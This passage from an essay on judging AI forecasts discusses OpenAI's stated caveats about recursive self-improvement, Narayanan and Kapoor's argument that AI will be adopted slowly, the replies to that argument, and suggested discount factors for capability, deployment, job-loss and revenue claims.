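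Admissions about the work itself may be more useful, because they bear directly on the date. OpenAI admitted that it hasn't yet found a way to reach full recursive self-improvement safely while keeping the systems aligned. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. The company also promised to slow or stop if it couldn't make a system safe enough. If it keeps that promise, its target could slip for reasons unrelated to ability, and a forecaster should allow for that too.

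### The case for slow adoption

The best-developed argument for discounting claims about AI's effects doesn't rely on anyone's record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made it in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

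"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent for slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, and change how they hired and trained people, before electric motors raised productivity. For AI, the paper cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

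Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the health-software company Epic to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Prospect added the example of radiology at the Mayo Clinic, where AI use and the number of radiologists grew together. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, though the payment rules for radiology make it an unusual case.

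Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) discusses predictions about the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the leader of the AI 2027 group, published in 2021. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but write that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. This is one forecaster, but his record suggests that a reader can reasonably believe someone about what AI will be able to do without believing their predictions about its social effects.

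Their view is hard to test. They say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because it concerns AI's effects, not its capabilities. When members of the AI 2027 group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025, a prediction with a date but no measure for checking it. They do acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

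Some of the replies are weak. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast. He cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but a commenter pointed out that the study had surveyed only doctors who already used such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

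A better reply accepts that institutions change slowly but denies that this tells us much about AI. *AI is not normal technology* makes this argument, and notes that programmers at some companies now write very little code by hand, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor had led readers to expect of product development. The reply is stronger when applied to AI research, because an AI company's agents can help design its next model without the company first having to persuade a hospital or rebuild a factory. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the disagreement, frames the question as whether a company can develop AGI in an "ivory tower" or only by putting AI to work in the world. If a company can do it in-house, a system able to do most mental work could exist before most offices use AI for more than routine tasks such as summarising meetings.

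Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much useful knowledge isn't written down, and that gaining more of it takes experiments on real people and organisations, which can't be hurried. This seems right for medicine, management and sales, but largely wrong for mathematics and much programming, where a computer can check the answer and AI has improved fastest. The slow-adoption argument is therefore a strong reason to discount claims about deployment and jobs, a moderate reason to discount claims about AGI when it is defined to cover every profession, and a weak reason to discount claims about OpenAI's automated researcher. The LessWrong essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

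### Guidance for each kind of claim

Capability claims deserve the lightest discount, if the speaker said in advance what would count as success. The recent ones with a measurable delay have slip factors between 1, for the research intern, and about 2.5, for AI writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Counting from October 2025, those factors put the automated researcher between March 2028 and late 2031. The sample is very small, and both companies measured their own results, so the true range should be wider, mostly at the late end. A claim that requires a machine to work unsupervised where errors are dangerous, or to use its hands as well as a person does, belongs with the deployment claims even if the speaker calls it a capability.

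The date in a deployment claim is worth considering only if it comes with a number of users, vehicles or sites. If the company already serves paying customers without human supervision, doubling the speaker's predicted time is a sensible start. If it has only a demonstration, it makes sense to multiply that time by four or five and estimate separately the probability that the company gives up first. It also helps to check how many people use the product, not just how many could. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI first released its slower, more careful "thinking" models in ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used them on a given day.

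For a forecast of job losses to come true, three things have to happen in turn: AI has to become able to do the work, employers have to adopt it, and they have to cut staff instead of selling more of what the staff produce. If each step has an even chance of happening by the speaker's date, given the steps before it, the forecast has one chance in eight. The speaker is usually an expert only on the first step, so the date is little help in predicting job losses. Payroll data are better evidence, especially data on how many beginners employers are hiring. Someone choosing a career should also ask whether a licensed person has to sign off on the work and whether customers would want much more of it if it were cheaper.

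Before discounting a revenue target, a reader can calculate the yearly growth it requires from current sales. IBM needed about 58 percent a year for ten years to reach $10 billion from Watson. Cruise was not yet charging for driverless rides when GM spoke of $50 billion in revenue, and a target set when sales are zero contains almost no information. Meeting a target shows only that customers paid, as dozens of hospitals did for Watson for Oncology.
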